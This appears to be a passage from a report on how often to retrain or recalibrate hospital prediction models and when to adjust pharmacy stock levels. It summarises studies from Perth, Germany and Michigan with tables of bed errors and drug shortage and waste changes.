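The most detailed test of retraining schedules comes from Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used 409,307 emergency visits between July 2018 and June 2024. The same team ran the adult study in which bed errors grew while AUROC improved. The children's model works the same way as the adult one, and its inputs include the triage nurse's free-text notes. The team used the first year only for training and validation, then simulated ten retraining schedules over the next five years.

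| Retraining | AUROC | Bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Fortnightly | 0.843 | 2.61 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Williams and colleagues found no significant difference in bed error between weekly retraining and fortnightly or monthly retraining. They call the two longer intervals non-inferior, which a test for a difference can't strictly show, but a gap of 0.16 beds hardly matters in practice. Retraining less often than monthly gave a significantly larger bed error. Retraining every three years matched the weekly AUROC but had more than twice the bed error, so a hospital that chose its schedule by AUROC could have picked one of the worst for predicting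 beds.

The model that the team never retrained stayed accurate until 2021 and then got worse. By 2024 its bed error was 10.6, more than a quarter of the roughly 38 children admitted each day, because it predicted too few admissions. With weekly retraining, the error that year was 1.8. But weekly retraining did not keep the error low when the number of visits swung suddenly. The error reached 5.0 in the third quarter of 2021, when daily visits varied most.

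The reported bed errors probably make the forecasts look more accurate than a bed manager would find them. The study defines bed error as the average of each day's absolute miss, but its best figures are below the 3.7 beds or so that chance alone would produce. As in the adult study, errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, in this case within each week of results the team collected. Chance would then contribute about 1.4 beds, close to the error of 1.3 beds in the best quarter. The ranking of the schedules would not change.

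Sometimes a smaller repair is enough. Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts only its probabilities, for example with Platt scaling:

> new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Recalibration multiplies the log-odds of a model's prediction by b and adds a, with both values estimated from recent outcomes. AUROC does not change as long as b is positive. If a model predicts a 20% chance of admission for patients who are now admitted 30% of the time, setting b to 1 and a to 0.54 raises the prediction to 30%. Most of the decline in Perth was in calibration, so monthly recalibration might have recovered much of the lost accuracy, but the study did not test it.

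An older study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, 2024), gives a reason for caution. It tested models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals on patients from 2018 or 2019 to 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any model at either hospital. But at the community hospital, the share of patients for whom the sepsis model raised alerts rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share who had sepsis was the same. At the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre, the alert rate stayed near 13%. Staff at both hospitals recorded more observations per patient each year, so fuller records alone cannot explain the rise at the community hospital.

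Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest recalibrating a model when only its calibration has shifted, and retraining it when it ranks patients less accurately or has become less clinically useful. In their study, calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, which they identified from discharge codes, but not for kidney injury, which they identified largely from laboratory values. They suspect that coding habits changed. If so, recalibration would fit the model to the new habits even though patients were no more or less ill than before. They had already excluded the heart centre's records from before 2017 because staff there had missed or failed to code many cases of delirium.

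### Quick adaptation or steady forecasts

A forecast that adapts quickly also reacts to noise. Suppose weekly use of a drug varies at random with a standard deviation of 20 vials. A four-week average then has a standard deviation of 10 vials, and a 16-week average has one of 5. If use rises permanently by 100 vials a week, the four-week average falls short by a total of 250 vials before it catches up, and the 16-week average by 850.

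Unsteady forecasts also cause problems, because planners keep revising their orders and may stop trusting the software. In *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) measured how much successive forecasts for the same date differed, using a mixed set of daily series and sales data from Walmart and online sellers. Global models, which learn from many series at once, generally gave steadier forecasts when retrained less often. For most of them, going a year without retraining reduced the accuracy of the central forecast by less than 5%. Older methods that fit each series separately became steadily less accurate.

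Zanotti's models and the triage model adapt to change differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the one from Perth. Zanotti's models take recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts can follow a change in level without retraining. The triage model has no input for the hospital's recent admission rate, so it can adjust to a change only through retraining or recalibration. A pharmacy model that uses recent consumption is closer to Zanotti's and may need retraining less often than the triage model. But the retail data contained no formulary switches or rationing, so they do not show how long such a pharmacy model could safely go without a check.

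Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, point out that deciding whether to retrain takes more than detecting a shift. Teams also have to weigh the resources retraining uses against the harm from worse predictions, and they usually have only a few past updates to judge from. In Perth, one retraining cycle took about five minutes on powerful hardware. For a hospital with similar equipment, the greater burden would probably be the staff time needed to check each new version.

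One compromise is to use a long history while conditions are stable and discard the older data after a confirmed change. *Learning When to Restart* (2025) develops this idea for ordering stock. The method works less well when stockouts hide the change.

### Changing the stock policy at the University of Michigan

A pharmacy's forecasts determine how much stock it holds, so a hospital can also ask when changing its stock levels is worth the trouble. Czerniak, Lavieri and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The benefits (or detriments) of adapting to demand disruptions*, using daily demand data from the university's Central Pharmacy for October 2019 to November 2021. They simulated a pharmacy that tops each drug up to a set level at regular intervals but sometimes cannot buy a drug because the supply chain has failed.

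Their adaptive policy compares average use over the last 56 days with the average on which the current stock level is based. If use has risen, it calculates the increase in the share of demand the pharmacy would now fail to meet. If use has fallen, it calculates the increase in the share of purchases that would now expire. It changes the stock level only when that increase exceeds a tolerance set by the pharmacy's managers.

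The table compares this policy with never changing the stock level, for six ready-to-use drugs with a 90-day shelf life. Both tolerances are five percentage points.

| Drug | Shortages, 10-day supply failures | Shortages, 90-day supply failures | Waste, 90-day supply failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocuronium (for intubation) | −63% | −25% | +22% |
| Cefazolin (antibiotic) | −88% | −37% | No change |
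| Oxytocin (induces labour) | −67% | −24% | −15% |
| Norepinephrine (raises blood pressure) | −60% | −2% | About 17 times as much |
| Avastin (cancer drug) | −11% | +14% | −52% |
| Labetalol (lowers blood pressure) | +14% | +6% | −50% |

Adapting the stock level helped most when demand rose and supply failures were short. Demand for rocuronium grew during the pandemic, so a fixed level left too little of it. Demand for labetalol fell, so a fixed level left too much, which wasted doses but protected patients when supply failed. Long failures reduced the benefit for most drugs because a pharmacy cannot raise its stock while it has no supplier. Adapting worked worst for norepinephrine, where it led to far more waste and almost no reduction in shortages.

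A pharmacy that manages more than 2,500 drugs cannot review them all, so Czerniak and colleagues ranked drugs by how far the expected increase in shortages or waste exceeded the tolerance. For example, if a rise in use would increase the unmet share of demand from 5% to 14% and the tolerance is five points, the drug scores four. They tested the ranking on 370 drugs with high total spending, updating only the top few every 30 days. Most of the benefit came from updating fewer than 5% of them at a time. When the limit was 2.5%, or about nine drugs, a wasted dose would have had to cost 3.5 times as much as a missing one to cancel out the gain. Updating made little difference when supply failures lasted nine months on average.

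A simple average did as well as more complex methods such as ARIMA, and even perfect knowledge of the next 56 days of demand improved the results little or not at all. The stock that the pharmacy held against supply failures probably also absorbed most forecasting errors. Czerniak and colleagues suggest averaging about 50 days of use, in whole weeks, because a much shorter window reacts to noise and a much longer one reacts too late. Updating every drug on a fixed 90-day schedule could perform very badly.

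The study is a simulation that assumes immediate delivery, but real orders took 36 to 72 hours. It also treats each drug separately. As use of ready-to-use labetalol fell, use of one of its substitutes rose, so a policy based on either product alone could have treated the substitution as a change in patients' needs.

### Extra stock while the hospital finds out

Extra stock lets a pharmacy keep supplying wards during the time it takes to notice a change and receive a larger order. If the pharmacy orders a fixed forecast quantity on fixed dates, the reserve it needs is:

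> reserve = extra use per day × (days to detect the change + days to deliver)

For the drug with normal use of 10 vials a day and a five-day delivery time, weekly checks detect rises of 10, 30 and 70 vials a week after an average of 73, 18 and 7 days. Covering the extra use until a larger order arrives would take reserves of about 111, 99 and 120 vials. These are similar because a smaller rise takes longer to detect but uses up stock more slowly. A reserve of about 12 days' normal use would cover all three in an average case, but not when detection is unusually slow. If the hospital reorders whenever stock falls to a set level, faster use triggers earlier orders, so the reserve has to cover only the extra use during one delivery, or 50 vials if use doubles.

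The reserve also keeps the demand record complete, so a monitor can see the full size of the rise.

In return, the hospital pays for storage and for vials that expire. A medicines supply manual from Management Sciences for Health (2012) describes the decision as a balance between the costs of stockouts, ordering and holding stock. Shelf life limits how much a pharmacy can hold without throwing some away. Twelve days' stock is well within that limit for most drugs in steady use, but almost any reserve of an antidote that a hospital uses once a year will partly expire.

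A large reserve can be expensive. The Michigan simulation started with 3,780 doses of labetalol to withstand 90-day supply failures, about as much as the hospital would use within the drug's 90-day shelf life. At $7 a dose, that stock is worth about $26,500, and storing it costs about $9,700 a year at the study's assumed holding cost of 0.1% of the price per day. If use fell by half, about 1,890 doses, worth some $13,000, would expire over the next 90 days. Some suppliers' contracts let the pharmacy return surplus stock. In the simulation, returns at full price reduced labetalol waste with almost no effect on shortages, but if a supplier refunded only part of the price, the hospital would lose the rest.
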